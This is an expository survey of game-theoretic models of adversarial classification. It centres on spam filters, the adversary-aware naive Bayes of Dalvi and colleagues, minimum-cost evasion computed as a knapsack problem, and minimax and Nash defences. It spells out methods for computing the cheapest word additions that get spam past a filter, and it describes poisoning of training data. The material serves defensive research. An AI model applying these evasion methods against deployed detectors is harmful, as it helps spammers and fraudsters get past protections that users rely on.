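# Game-theoretic models of adversarial classification and adversary-aware learners

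## Classification when the data react to the classifier

Adversarial classification is the branch of machine learning concerned with classifiers that people try to evade. Spam filters are the standard example, and fraud and malware detectors are others. Researchers often model these systems as a game between a learner, who trains the classifier, and an attacker, who changes the inputs. They give each player its own cost function and work out which classifier does best once the attacker has reacted to it. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) presented the pioneering model of this kind.

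SpamAssassin, an open-source spam filter, illustrates the problem. It has several hundred rules, each of which looks for a pattern such as a deliberate misspelling of "Viagra". Each match adds to a message's score, and a message whose score passes a threshold counts as spam. In *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*, Calais Guerra, Guedes and colleagues ran six releases of the filter, dated 2002 to 2009, on about 2.2 million spam messages from 1998 to 2010, and counted how many of each release's new rules matched the average message. The count fell after the release came out in five of the six cases, and the sixth release was probably too recent to judge. The January 2007 ruleset was the best of the six for more than 65% of the spam sent in 2006, but for less than 30% of the spam sent in 2007.

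Calais Guerra and colleagues take this as a sign that spammers abandon tactics once filters detect them. That is probably part of the explanation, but the pattern alone cannot establish it. Developers write rules from the spam they have already seen, so a ruleset would fit the preceding year best even if spam changed for reasons unrelated to filters. The evidence from individual tactics is mixed. Spammers gave up HTML tricks for disguising text around the time a 2004 release began to detect them. But they put illegal characters in subject lines more often after a 2003 release began checking for them, and cut back only after 2008.

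Simulations isolate the cause better because the experimenter can hold everything fixed except the attacker's changes. Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, trained a naive Bayes filter, a common type that adds up the evidence from each word as if the words were independent. They then let a simulated spammer insert one word into each spam message, using a word that is common in legitimate mail and rare in spam. Accuracy fell from 0.886 to 0.761, and the share of spam that the filter missed rose from 0.19 to 0.50, though the 0.50 figure varied widely between repetitions. When Dalvi and colleagues allowed up to twenty added words, a filter that had missed 94 of 481 spam messages missed all 481.

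### What the learner assumes

A classifier is a function that takes a description of an input, such as the words in a message, and returns a label, such as "spam" or "legitimate". A spam filter makes a false positive when it blocks a legitimate message, and a false negative when it lets spam through. Fawcett, in *"In Vivo" Spam Filtering*, points out that false positives are usually far worse, because a missed spam message irritates the user slightly, while a blocked message may be an important one that the user never sees. He concludes that accuracy is a misleading measure of a filter because it counts both errors equally.

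If blocking a legitimate message is k times as bad as letting a spam message through, a filter minimizes expected loss by blocking a message only when the probability that it is spam exceeds k/(k + 1). With k = 10, the threshold is about 0.91. One early filter that Fawcett cites used 0.999, which corresponds to k = 999. A high threshold makes evasion easier, since with k = 10 a spammer only has to lower a message's estimated spam probability to about 0.91, rather than 0.5, to get it delivered.

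The learner estimates these probabilities from old messages whose true labels it knows. The usual assumption is that old and future messages are independent draws from one distribution, p(x, y), where x is the message and y its true label. If that holds, the classifier's error rate on old messages kept out of training should be about the same as its error rate on new ones. The assumption fails for spam because, as Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012) explain in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, senders design their message templates specifically to score low with popular filters. This changes the distribution of messages that the filters receive.

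### Drift and reaction

Machine learning has long had methods for data that change over time, a problem known as concept drift, and much of the change in spam is ordinary drift. Fawcett combined an archive of spam from 2002 with his own legitimate mail and found that the weekly share of spam ranged from about 0.67 to 0.99. Topics also change, as in April 2003, when advertisements for "Iraq's Most Wanted" playing cards flooded inboxes and soon died down. Neither kind of change requires spammers to know or care about filters. Fawcett treats them separately from the changes spammers make to evade filters, such as writing "v.ia.g.ra" or inserting invisible HTML comments in the middle of words.

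A drift method typically gives more weight to recent data or retrains at intervals. Dalvi and colleagues object that such methods allow the data to change over time but not in response to the classifier. An ordinary learner picks the classifier C with the lowest expected loss under the data distribution p. A learner that tracks drift replaces p with an up-to-date estimate p_t for the current period t, and holds p_t fixed while it compares candidates. With an attacker present, each candidate C has its own distribution, p_C, because the attacker would send different messages against different filters. If two candidates are tested on the same mail, at most one of them is tested on the mail it would receive in use.

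The drift tracker lacks a response map, a rule that gives the inputs the attacker would send in response to each classifier the learner might deploy. An adversary-aware learner has some version of this map and chooses its classifier by how well it performs after the attacker has reacted.

A side experiment by Dalvi and colleagues suggests that a change in the source of mail can harm a filter far less than changes made by an adversary. They trained filters on mail from a linguistics mailing list and tested them on a different collection, in which the legitimate messages concerned conferences and jobs. These filters did only marginally worse than filters trained on the second collection, whereas twenty well-chosen words had made the naive Bayes filter fail completely. The experiment used only one pair of small collections and left out their differing proportions of spam, so it doesn't establish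 that drift is generally harmless.

Retraining is still worth the effort. Calais Guerra and colleagues found that in 2010 the newest ruleset was the best match for about 60% of spam, while older rulesets did better on the rest. Many spammers were evidently still using old tactics, perhaps because they relied on old bulk-mailing software. A filter that learns from past mail works well enough against them.

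### Evasion and poisoning

Retraining gives the attacker another way to attack the filter, because the attacker wrote some of the mail that the filter learns from. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks on machine learning by the stage at which they occur. In poisoning, the attacker interferes with training, for instance by inserting or altering training examples. In evasion, the attacker changes the inputs to a classifier that is already trained. A spammer evades a filter by rewording an advertisement so that the current filter delivers it. A spammer poisons a filter by sending thousands of messages full of ordinary business vocabulary, so that the next version will treat that vocabulary as a sign of spam.

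The distinction between evasion and tampering with training data can blur when a filter retrains constantly, because evasive messages later become training examples. The game-theoretic models that grew out of spam filtering still deal mainly with evasion. Dalvi and colleagues, for example, explicitly assume that the attacker has not tampered with the data used to train the initial classifier.

### The vocabulary of games

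A small example with invented numbers introduces most of the terms. A mail provider chooses between a lenient filter and a strict one. A spammer chooses between a plain advertisement, which both filters block, and a reworded one, which gets past the lenient filter every time and the strict filter half the time. The provider loses 10 from a fully delivered campaign and 5 from a half-delivered one. It also loses 6 if it uses the strict filter, which blocks some legitimate mail. The spammer earns 8 from full delivery and 4 from half delivery, but rewording costs it 5, mostly in lost sales, because customers find the new text harder to follow.

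| | Spammer sends plain message | Spammer sends reworded message |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient filter | Provider's cost 0; spammer's profit 0 | Provider's cost 10; spammer's profit 3 |
| Strict filter | Provider's cost 6; spammer's profit 0 | Provider's cost 11; spammer's profit −1 |

The players are the provider and the spammer, and what each gains or loses depends on both choices. The 5 the spammer gives up by rewording is its manipulation cost. A player's best response is the action that gives it the best outcome, given what the other player does. The spammer's best response to the lenient filter is to reword, and its best response to the strict filter is to send the plain message and give up on delivery.

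The lenient filter is the provider's best response in both columns, since 0 is less than 6 and 10 is less than 11. A drift tracker will therefore deploy the lenient filter whichever kind of mail it has been receiving. This is a mistake, because the spammer will then reword and the provider will lose 10.

That outcome is also a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player gains by switching alone. If only the provider switched, to the strict filter, its cost would rise to 11, and if only the spammer switched, back to the plain message, it would lose its profit of 3. The concept suits situations where each player acts without seeing the other's move.

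In a Stackelberg game, one player, the leader, commits first, and the other, the follower, sees the commitment and reacts. Suppose the provider installs its filter and the spammer can study it before writing anything. The provider should now choose the strict filter, because the spammer's best response is then the plain message and the provider loses 6 instead of 10. The strict filter is the worse choice against either message taken by itself, and its only advantage is that it makes rewording unprofitable. Brückner and colleagues caution that the fully informed follower is usually a pessimistic approximation, since neither mail providers nor credit card companies publish complete descriptions of their defences.

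All this reasoning assumes common knowledge, meaning that each player knows the other's costs and options, knows that the other knows, and so on. The provider had to know that rewording costs the spammer 5. If the true figure were 3, the spammer would gain 1 by rewording against the strict filter, and a provider committed to that filter would lose 11, the worst result in the table. Dalvi and colleagues make this assumption but grant that it is unlikely to hold in practice, and suggest that each side can at least make a rough guess. Rios Insua and colleagues call it unrealistic in security, where adversaries try to conceal their costs and options.

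### Why spam is not a zero-sum game

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. Assuming such a game means expecting the attacker to do as much damage as possible. The learner should then use the minimax, or worst-case, defence, which is the classifier whose largest loss over all attacks considered feasible is smallest. The assumption is convenient because finding this classifier requires knowing only the learner's losses and what the attacker can do.

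The provider in the example would be wrong to assume the worst case. The lenient filter's largest loss is 10 and the strict filter's is 11, so a defender that minimizes its worst-case loss keeps the lenient filter and loses 10. With the strict filter it would have lost only 6, because the spammer would have to reword its messages to inflict the loss of 11, and would lose money by doing so.

Spam costs its victims far more than it earns spammers, which makes a zero-sum model look odd but does not rule it out. Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. The ratio of roughly 100 to 1 is only an order of magnitude, because it compares American costs with global gross revenue. Even if every dollar that spammers gained cost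 everyone else exactly $100, the two sides would still have perfectly opposed interests, and rescaling one side's payoffs would make the game zero-sum.

The learner's and attacker's interests are not exactly opposed, because some outcomes hurt one side without helping the other. The clearest case is blocked legitimate mail, for which the learner loses 10, 100 or 1,000 units per message in the experiments of Dalvi and colleagues, depending on the setting, while the attacker gains nothing. Conversely, a spammer who garbles an advertisement loses sales, and the provider gains nothing from those lost sales if the message still arrives. Brückner and colleagues similarly argue that a criminal's goal of making money from phished accounts is not the reverse of a mail provider's goal of catching as much spam as possible with almost no false positives. For this reason, they consider the minimax strategy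 often too pessimistic.

The zero-sum model fits some attackers better. Someone who wants to make a filter unusable, whatever resources that takes, has goals almost directly opposed to the provider's. A provider that knew it faced such an attacker would have good reason to design its learner for the worst case.

The provider in the example could choose well because it had an opponent model, a representation of the attacker's options, costs or goals that it could use to predict the attacker's behaviour. Does the best defence always have to model what the attacker wants, or is it often enough to know what the attacker can do? The provider also went slightly beyond sorting mail, because it picked the strict filter for its effect on the spammer's behaviour. Does building this sort of reasoning into a narrow service, an AI system made for one bounded task, move it towards agency, meaning that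 it chooses outputs for their effects on the world? The answer matters because some proposals for safe AI rely on services staying narrow.

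## The cheapest evasion and the classifier's reply

A response map is hard to compute because it has to cover every message a spammer might send. Dalvi and colleagues computed one for an attacker who faces a naive Bayes filter. They assume the attacker finds the cheapest set of changes that gets each spam message delivered. The learner repeats the attacker's calculation to work out what mail will arrive, then builds a second filter for that mail.

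Each player tries to make its average score, or utility, as high as possible. The learner's score for a message depends on the label it gives and on the true label. It may also have to pay to measure features, which are the separate items in the description of an input, such as whether a certain word occurs. Measurement costs almost nothing in spam filtering, but in counter-terrorism it can take many staff and expensive equipment. The two expected utilities are:

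Learner: Σ P(x, y) × [U_C(C(A(x)), y) − measurement costs]

Attacker: Σ P(x, y) × [U_A(C(A(x)), y) − W(x, A(x))]

Here x is the original message, y is its true label, and A(x) is the message the attacker sends in its place. C(A(x)) is the label the filter gives the message it receives. U_C and U_A are the values of that label to the filter and the attacker, given y, and W is the manipulation cost, summed over all changed features. The sums run over all messages and both true labels. The attacker can alter only spam, so A(x) = x for legitimate mail.

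With n yes-or-no features there are 2^n possible messages and 2^(2^n) possible classifiers, so computing a Nash equilibrium is generally infeasible. Dalvi and colleagues therefore follow a sequence of moves in which the learner deploys an ordinary filter, the attacker chooses its best response to that filter, and the learner chooses its best response to the attack. Rios Insua and colleagues call this scheme "forward myopic" because each player responds to the other's last move without anticipating later moves.

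### A filter that adds up evidence

Because naive Bayes treats words as independent, it can multiply their likelihoods, which amounts to adding their logarithms:

log [P(spam | x) / P(legitimate | x)] = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σ log [P(x_i | spam) / P(x_i | legitimate)]

The left-hand side is the message's log odds, and each term in the sum is one feature's contribution. A word that is common in spam and rare elsewhere raises the total, and a word with the opposite pattern lowers it.

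The filter blocks a message when its log odds of being spam exceed a threshold set by the learner's payoffs for correct and wrong labels. In one experiment, a correct label is worth 1, a missed spam message −1, and a blocked legitimate message −10. A wrong label therefore leaves the learner 11 worse off on legitimate mail and 2 worse off on spam, so the threshold is log(11/2), or about 1.7. Dalvi and colleagues call the amount by which a message exceeds the threshold its gap, which the attacker has to remove to get the message delivered.

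The additive form helps the attacker as much as the learner. Adding a given word lowers the log odds by the same amount whatever else the message contains, so a spammer who knows the filter can evaluate each change separately.

### The cheapest disguise

Dalvi and colleagues call the cheapest altered version of a message that naive Bayes will deliver its minimum-cost camouflage. For every feature and every value it could take, let δ be 1 if the attacker makes that change and 0 if not. The attacker then solves an integer programme, an optimization problem whose unknowns must be whole numbers:

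minimize Σ cost × δ, subject to Σ reduction in log odds × δ ≥ gap, with at most one change per feature.

The spammer's problem is nearly the same as the knapsack problem, in which a hiker packs the most valuable set of items that stays within a weight limit. The spammer needs a certain total reduction in the log odds at the lowest total cost. Always choosing the word with the most reduction per unit of cost can miss the best solution. Suppose the gap is 2.5, "budget" lowers the log odds by 2 at a cost of 2, and "conference" lowers them by 2.5 at a cost of 3. "Budget" gives more reduction per unit of cost but doesn't close the gap, so the spammer has to add "conference" too, for a total cost of 5. "Conference" alone would close the gap at a cost of 3. The general problem is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the number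 of features.

Dynamic programming, which builds the solution to a large problem from stored solutions to smaller ones, avoids this if all log odds are first rounded to whole units. Let F(i, w) be the lowest cost of reducing the log odds by w units by changing only the first i features. For each value that feature i could take, including its present one, the algorithm adds the cost of switching to that value to F(i − 1, w − r), where r is the resulting reduction in log odds. F(i, w) is the smallest total. F is zero when w is zero or less, and infinite when w is positive and no features remain. The running time is at most proportional to the gap, measured in units, times the total number of feature values. Smaller units give a more exact answer but take longer.

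In an invented example, spam and legitimate mail are equally common and both errors are equally bad, so the log-odds threshold is zero. A spam message x has a likelihood of 0.01218 as spam and 0.001 as legitimate mail. The ratio is 12.18, and its natural logarithm, 2.5, is the gap the spammer has to close. Adding "agenda" lowers the log odds by 1.5 and adding "minutes" lowers them by 1.2, at a cost of 1 each. In units of 0.1, the gap is 25 and the reductions are 15 and 12. Without "minutes", "agenda" covers only 15 of the 25 units. With "minutes", 13 units remain, and "agenda" covers them. The lowest-cost disguise therefore uses both words, at a total cost of 2, and lowers the log odds to −0.2.

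The attacker uses the disguise only if it costs less than delivery is worth. If a delivered message earns 20 and a blocked one earns nothing, the spammer spends 2 on the two words and keeps 18. If delivery earns only 1.5, the spammer sends x unchanged and the filter blocks it. Dalvi and colleagues derive a shortcut from this rule. If the best change lowers the log odds by 1.5 per unit of cost and delivery is worth 20, no disguise worth using can lower them by more than 30, so the program can skip any message that needs a larger reduction.

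### Counting the disguised originals

The learner knows all this and can work backwards. Disguises do not affect legitimate mail or the overall proportion of spam. They change only the likelihood that a spam message will arrive in a given form x', and the learner replaces the old likelihood with a new one:

P_A(x' | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), summed over every x for which A(x) = x'.

The sum covers every spam message that the attacker would disguise as x', plus x' itself if the attacker would leave it unchanged. The rest of the filter's calculation stays the same.

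In the two-word example, three kinds of spam end up as the message with both words. One is x, and the other two already contain one of the words by chance and need only the missing one. Suppose that adding either word halves a message's likelihood as legitimate mail, and that delivery is worth 20 to the spammer. The table gives the number of messages of each form per million spam messages and per million legitimate ones.

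| Form of the message | Legitimate | Spam before disguise | Ratio | Spam after disguise | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1,000 | 12,182 | 12.2 | 0 | 0 |
| x with "agenda" | 500 | 1,359 | 2.7 | 0 | 0 |
| x with "minutes" | 500 | 1,835 | 3.7 | 0 | 0 |
| x with both words | 250 | 205 | 0.82 | 15,581 | 62.3 |

Naive Bayes blocks the first three forms but delivers the last one, whose ratio is 0.82. Once the learner counts the three disguised originals, that ratio rises to about 62, and the learner blocks the last form too.

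The new filter also delivers the other three forms, including the plain advertisement, because it is built on the assumption that spammers no longer send them. If that assumption holds, the filter stops all the spam in the table and blocks only 250 legitimate messages per million, compared with 2,000 for naive Bayes. It blocks fewer because the attacker has in effect moved its spam out of a region that it shared with a lot of legitimate mail.

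With a large vocabulary, the learner cannot check every possible original message to see whether x' is its minimum-cost disguise. Dalvi and colleagues narrow the search in two steps. The learner first tests, for each word in x', whether naive Bayes would still deliver the message without it. If so, a spammer seeking the minimum-cost disguise would not have added that word. In the example, removing "agenda" raises the log odds from −0.2 to 1.3 and removing "minutes" raises them to 1.0, so both words could belong to a disguise. A word that lowered the log odds by only 0.1 would be ruled out, because removing it would raise them only to −0.1 and the message would still be delivered.

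The next step depends on a theorem. If x' is the cheapest disguise of an original x, it is also the cheapest disguise of every message h that lies partway between them, with some of the changes already made. To see why, suppose that h had a cheaper disguise z. The attacker could then have gone from x to h and from there to z, and paid less than the cost of x'. A direct change never costs more than a detour, so z would have been a cheaper disguise for x too, which contradicts the starting assumption. In symbols:

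W(x, z) ≤ W(x, h) + W(h, z) < W(x, h) + W(h, x') = W(x, x').

The learner can therefore test changes one at a time, undoing a single change in x' and checking whether x' is the cheapest disguise of the resulting message. If it isn't, the learner can ignore every original that involves that change, however many other changes it also involves. The learner can recover every original that the adversary would disguise as x' by undoing some combination of the changes that pass this test.

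The theorem also bounds the sum. Every message that differs from x' by one surviving change is a true disguised original, so their likelihoods add up to a lower bound. Adding up the likelihoods for all combinations of surviving changes gives an upper bound, because some combinations may have a different cheapest disguise. The learner can often decide from these bounds alone. In the example, x' and the two originals with one word missing give a ratio of 3,399 to 250, or 13.6, which is more than enough to block the message. Dalvi and colleagues found that the lower bound worked well in practice.

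### The spam experiments

Dalvi and colleagues tried the method on two email collections. Ling-Spam contains 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages sent to it. Email-Data contains 642 legitimate messages about conferences and jobs and 789 spam messages. They split each collection into ten parts and tested filters on each part after training them on the other nine.

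The simulated spammer earned 20 for each delivered spam message and attacked in one of three ways. In the first, it lost 1 for each word it added, so it could add up to 20. In the second, it lost 0.1 for each character in the words it added, up to 200 characters in all. In the third, it lost 1 for each word it replaced with a synonym from WordNet, a database of English word meanings. The learner earned 1 for each correct label and lost 1 for each missed spam message. The penalty for blocking a legitimate message was 10, 100 or 1,000.

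The table gives the results on Ling-Spam. Each cell shows the number of spam messages missed, followed by the number of legitimate messages blocked.

| Mail | Filter | Penalty 10 | Penalty 100 | Penalty 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untampered | Naive Bayes | 94; 2 | 124; 1 | 165; 1 |
| Words added, cost per word | Naive Bayes | 481; 2 | 481; 1 | 481; 1 |
| Words added, cost per word | Adversary-aware | 93; 0 | 123; 0 | 164; 0 |
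| Words added, cost per character | Naive Bayes | 477; 2 | 477; 1 | 477; 1 |
| Words added, cost per character | Adversary-aware | 94; 0 | 124; 0 | 165; 0 |
| Synonyms | Naive Bayes | 408; 2 | 413; 1 | 414; 1 |
| Synonyms | Adversary-aware | 164; 1 | 196; 0 | 229; 0 |

When the spammer could add words, the adversary-aware filter missed 93 spam messages at the lowest penalty, almost exactly as many as naive Bayes had missed before any tampering. A spammer has no reason to alter a message that already gets through, so the close match suggests that the new filter caught nearly all the altered messages and that most of the ones it missed were unaltered.

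The adversary-aware filter recovered less fully from the synonym attack. This attack was weaker because most words have few synonyms, and naive Bayes still caught 73 of the 481 messages. But the adversary-aware filter missed 164, far more than the 94 missed in untampered mail. Part of that difference may come from how messages are represented rather than from the attack. The synonym scenario represents a message as a sequence of word positions, while the scenarios with added words record only which words are present, yet Dalvi and colleagues give a single untampered baseline for all three.

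On Email-Data, where more than half the messages are spam, the attacks pushed the average utility of naive Bayes below zero, while the adversary-aware filter still caught a large share of the spam. Both players needed less than 5 milliseconds per message on average, except for the spammer who tried to add as few characters as possible. That spammer needed about 500 milliseconds because words differ in length, so adding the most effective words first no longer finds the disguise with the fewest added characters.

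With a cost per added word and the highest penalty, 1,000, the counts in the table imply an average utility of about 0.32 for naive Bayes and 0.89 for the adversary-aware filter. These figures need some care because about three-fifths of the difference comes from one legitimate message that naive Bayes blocked. The counts of missed spam are much firmer evidence, though Ling-Spam is a small collection. *A Single-Loop Gradient Algorithm for Pessimistic Bilevel Optimization via Smooth Approximation* (2025) still tests on it, but also uses collections of up to 75,419 messages.

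The drop in blocked legitimate mail, from two messages to none, would be too small to mean much by itself, but it fits the pattern in the two-word example, and a later experiment found the same effect on more mail. Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Classification: An Adversarial Risk Analysis Approach*, built a filter that assigns probabilities to the attacker's possible disguises. They tested it on 4,601 emails, 1,813 of them spam, against a spammer who could add one word. Its accuracy on the attacked mail was above 0.9, higher than naive Bayes achieved on the same mail before the attack. They attribute most of the improvement to fewer false positives. Spammers in their model rarely send a message unaltered, so an unaltered message that looks like spam is probably legitimate.

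### A game that does not settle

In practice a spammer would notice that the disguises had stopped working. Dalvi and colleagues simulated further rounds on Ling-Spam in which the spammer added words. The exact best response to the adversary-aware filter would have been hard to compute, because that filter no longer just adds up evidence word by word. They therefore let the attacker train a naive Bayes imitation on the current filter's labels and compute its next disguises against that. The learner based its next reply on the same imitation. This shortcut was reasonable because the imitations performed about as well as the filters they copied.

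The adversary-aware filter did much better than plain naive Bayes in every round, and its advantage was largest when the penalty was 1,000. But the game never reached an equilibrium, and the learner's utility alternated between two values.

The cause was that each side responded to the previous round, so the words that the filter treated as signs of legitimate mail kept changing. Suppose "agenda" is one of the strongest such signs in the first round. The spammer adds it to many messages, so the next filter, trained on those messages, no longer treats it as a sign of legitimate mail. The spammer then switches to other words. "Agenda" becomes rare in spam again, the following filter treats it as innocent, and the spammer goes back to using it.

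In *A Game Theoretical Framework for Adversarial Learning*, Kantarcioglu, Xi and Clifton analysed a version of this game in which the attacker considers the learner's best reply before altering its spam. They found that this version can reach a state that neither side wants to leave, so the game need not go on forever. The endless cycle may therefore result more from the players' failure to look ahead than from the conflict itself.

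### What the players know

Besides common knowledge of costs and values, the model assumes that the attacker knows the word probabilities inside the filter. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, call this perfect knowledge unrealistic, since real attackers have to learn about a filter by observation and experiment. Evasion is harder without this knowledge, but still possible. Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008), in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks*, describe earlier tests in which spammers got no feedback from the filter. Adding words picked at random from a dictionary made a message more likely to be blocked. Getting the average spam message through took about 150 words that were frequent in legitimate mail and rare in spam. The simulated spammer of Dalvi and colleagues needed at most 20, but the comparison is rough because the filters and the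 mail were different.

The learner's mistakes can do more damage. Suppose delivery is worth only 1.5 to the spammer in the two-word example, but the learner believes it is worth 20. Disguising x has a cost of 2, which is more than delivery is worth, so the spammer leaves x undisguised. The new filter delivers the message because the learner expected the disguise. It misses 12,182 of the 15,581 spam messages per million in the table, or 78%, whereas ordinary naive Bayes would have missed 22%. The opposite mistake does no harm here. If the learner believes delivery is worth 1.5 when it is worth 20, all the spam arrives as the message with both words, which the filter still blocks at a ratio of 13.6.

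Naveiro and colleagues ran a test of this kind by varying how likely the attacker thought the filter was to catch a given message. A filter built on common knowledge did about as well as one that allowed for uncertainty when the attacker's beliefs matched the learner's assumptions. When the beliefs were far from those assumptions, the common-knowledge filter lost accuracy, while the other stayed accurate.

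Even a learner who knows every cost may not know which disguise the attacker will pick. If a third word had the same effect as "agenda", the spammer would have several disguises for x that all cost 2, and the learner's sum would be right only if it guessed the spammer's choice. The proof of the theorem on partway messages also assumes a single cheapest disguise. Ties must be common when every added word costs the same. The simulated spammer broke them by adding the most effective words first, which a real spammer might not do. *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation* (2025) addresses this problem in a model where the spammer may change a message only as long as its meaning is preserved. It proves that the spammer can have several equally good disguises, and it has the learner prepare for the one that would harm it most.

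This limits what the Ling-Spam results can show. Jorgensen and colleagues point out that filtering becomes trivial if the learner has exact information about how the attacker altered each message, because it could restore the originals. The adversary-aware filter had nearly as much information, since it was tested against the same attacker it modelled. Its results are probably close to the best that such a defence can achieve.

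Clean training data are also hard to get. The learner needs to know what spammers would send if there were no filter. *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains* (Li and Vorobeychik, 2018) explicitly makes the same assumption and treats each malicious message in the training data as the one its sender would ideally have sent. But spammers have been evading filters for years, so an archive of real spam already contains disguised messages. A learner that treats the archive as clean will calculate how spammers would disguise messages that have already been disguised.

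The attacker's failure to expect the learner's reply is, to my mind, the weakest point of the model.

Li and Vorobeychik, like Kantarcioglu and colleagues, note that Dalvi and colleagues model only the first two steps of the exchange, so the attacker never responds to the robust filter. In the two-word example, the new filter delivers the plain advertisement, so a spammer who works this out would leave out both words and send the original. The learner's best reply is then to go back to naive Bayes, which makes the disguise worthwhile again.

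A filter that blocked all four forms of the message would stop the spam whichever form the spammer chose. It would block 2,250 legitimate messages per million and stop 15,581 spam messages per million, which is worthwhile when both kinds of mail are equally common and both errors are equally bad. The learner in this model never chooses that filter because blocking the other three forms would lose 2,000 legitimate messages per million and catch no spam from an attacker who always uses the disguise.

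## Simultaneous moves: worst-case, Nash and randomised classifiers

In the two-word example, the worst-case defence is the filter that blocks all four forms of the message. Per million spam and million legitimate messages, it makes 2,250 errors whatever the spammer does. Naive Bayes makes 17,581 errors if the spammer uses the disguise, and the adversary-aware filter makes 15,626 if the spammer doesn't use it. When nobody tampers with the mail, the worst-case filter makes only 45 more errors than naive Bayes, which makes 2,205.

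The learner can find this filter without guessing the spammer's next move, so the endless cycle of replies never starts. It solves a minimax problem:

minimize over w [ maximum over feasible Ẋ of L(w, Ẋ) ]

Here w stands for the classifier's settings, Ẋ for the messages after the attacker has altered them, and L for the learner's loss. The attacker's profits and costs do not appear.

### Preparing for the worst

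The main choice in a minimax model is what counts as feasible. Lanckriet, El Ghaoui and colleagues (2002), in *A Robust Minimax Approach to Classification*, assume that the learner knows only the mean and covariance of each of two classes (the average of every feature and how the features vary together). They look for the classifier with the lowest worst-case probability of error under any distributions with those means and covariances.

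Suppose a filter uses a single feature, a spam score. Legitimate mail has a mean score of 0 and a standard deviation of 3, and spam has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2. A threshold of 6 is two standard deviations from both means. By a standard inequality, at most 1/(1 + 2²), or 20%, of either class can fall on the wrong side, whatever the shape of the distributions. If both were bell curves, only about 2.3% would. The guarantee holds only while the means and covariances stay the same, and a spammer can lower the mean score of spam by adding innocent words to every message. Lanckriet and colleagues offer a version that allows for errors in the estimated means and covariances, which might cover a small shift.

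Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, model tampering more directly. Their imagined opponent deletes up to K features from each message and always picks the deletions that do the most harm. They apply this to a support vector machine, a common classifier that adds up weighted features and tries to leave a margin between the two classes. Its usual loss is zero if the features' contributions towards the correct label add up to at least 1, and otherwise equals the shortfall. The worst-case version first removes the K largest contributions:

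worst-case loss = max(0, 1 − (total contribution − K largest contributions))

Suppose a spam message has five telltale words whose contributions total 3, and the spammer can delete one of them (K = 1). If "Viagra" contributes 2.6 and the other four words 0.1 each, deleting "Viagra" leaves only 0.4 and a loss of 0.6. If each word contributes 0.6, any single deletion leaves 2.4 and no loss. Training on the worst-case loss therefore spreads the weight over many words. The computation is manageable because finding the worst deletions only requires ranking the contributions. Globerson and Roweis turn the training problem into a quadratic programme, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently, and put its practical limit at around a thousand messages with a thousand features.

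They trained this classifier on 50 emails at a time and deleted features from the test messages. On a public collection of 4,601 emails, it made fewer errors than an ordinary support vector machine, even when they deleted nothing. They suggest the ordinary method may have overfitted its small training sample. On a second collection of 5,000 emails, it again did better than the support vector machine until they had deleted about 20 features. After that, neither classifier did better than always guessing the more common class.

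These results are weak evidence about real attackers. In their tests on handwritten digits, whose design the spam tests followed, Globerson and Roweis deleted features at random instead of choosing the most harmful ones. They also chose K using held-out examples with the same amount of deletion as the test set, so the learner was tuned in advance to the level of tampering in the test.

The choice of K also shows that a worst-case defence cannot ignore the attacker's motives entirely. Globerson and Roweis limit the attacker to K deletions because an opponent who could delete every feature would leave nothing to classify. A real spammer could send an empty message but has no reason to, because it would sell nothing. K crudely approximates this manipulation cost by making the first K deletions free and any more impossible.

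### The Nash prediction game

Brückner and colleagues consider worst-case defences too pessimistic when the players' interests only partly conflict, so they give the attacker its own cost function. In their Nash prediction game, the learner chooses a classifier and the attacker chooses how to alter the mail, and neither sees the other's choice before making its own. The attacker represents everyone who sends mail, including legitimate senders.

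One version builds on logistic regression, a standard method that adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability. The players' costs are:

Learner: Σ c_i × log(1 + e^(−y_i w·ẋ_i)) + ρ_L × ½‖w‖²

Attacker: Σ a_i × log(1 + e^(w·ẋ_i)) + ρ_A × (1/n) Σ ½‖ẋ_i − x_i‖²

The sums run over n training messages. Message i has original features x_i and altered features ẋ_i, and its label y_i is +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail. The filter's weights are w, and w·ẋ_i is the altered message's spam score. The factors c_i and a_i measure how much message i matters to each player, and each set adds up to 1.

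The learner's loss rises when spam gets a low score or legitimate mail a high one. Its second term is a regularizer, a penalty on large weights that limits overfitting to the training sample. The attacker's loss rises with the score of any message, because no sender wants to be blocked. It also includes a term for altering mail, proportional to the squared distance between the old and new features. The parameter ρ_A sets the weight of this term.

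The attacker's best response follows from setting the derivative of its cost to zero. If all messages matter equally, and no limit on the size of the changes gets in the way, the result is

ẋ_i = x_i − (s_i / ρ_A) × w

where s_i is the filter's estimate of the probability that the altered message is spam. The attacker reduces the features that count against the message and increases those that count in its favour. It makes larger changes to messages that the filter is likely to block, and smaller changes when ρ_A is high.

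The same formula explains why legitimate mail hardly changes in this model, although its senders are free to change it. For most legitimate messages, s_i is close to zero. On mail from an email provider, Brückner and colleagues found that the equilibrium attack added the equivalent of 22.5 words to the average spam message and deleted 31.2, compared with 0.7 and 1.0 for the average legitimate message. The changes can be fractions of a word because the model treats features as continuous, although a real message either contains a word or doesn't.

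### When equilibrium is a sensible choice

Brückner and colleagues argue that playing a Nash equilibrium is rational only under four assumptions. The players must move at the same time, know both cost functions and all available actions, and each try to minimise their own cost. The game must also have only one equilibrium. If there were two, the learner might choose its move from one and the attacker from the other, and the result could be arbitrarily bad for either player.

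At least one equilibrium exists in this game, because both costs are smooth and bowl-shaped in each player's own choice and the available actions are bounded. For logistic regression, Brückner and colleagues prove that there is exactly one if

ρ_L × ρ_A ≥ n × Σ c_i × a_i

When every message matters equally to both players, the right-hand side is 1. The learner then needs ρ_L to be at least 10 if altering mail carries a small penalty (ρ_A = 0.1), but only at least 0.1 if the penalty is large (ρ_A = 10).

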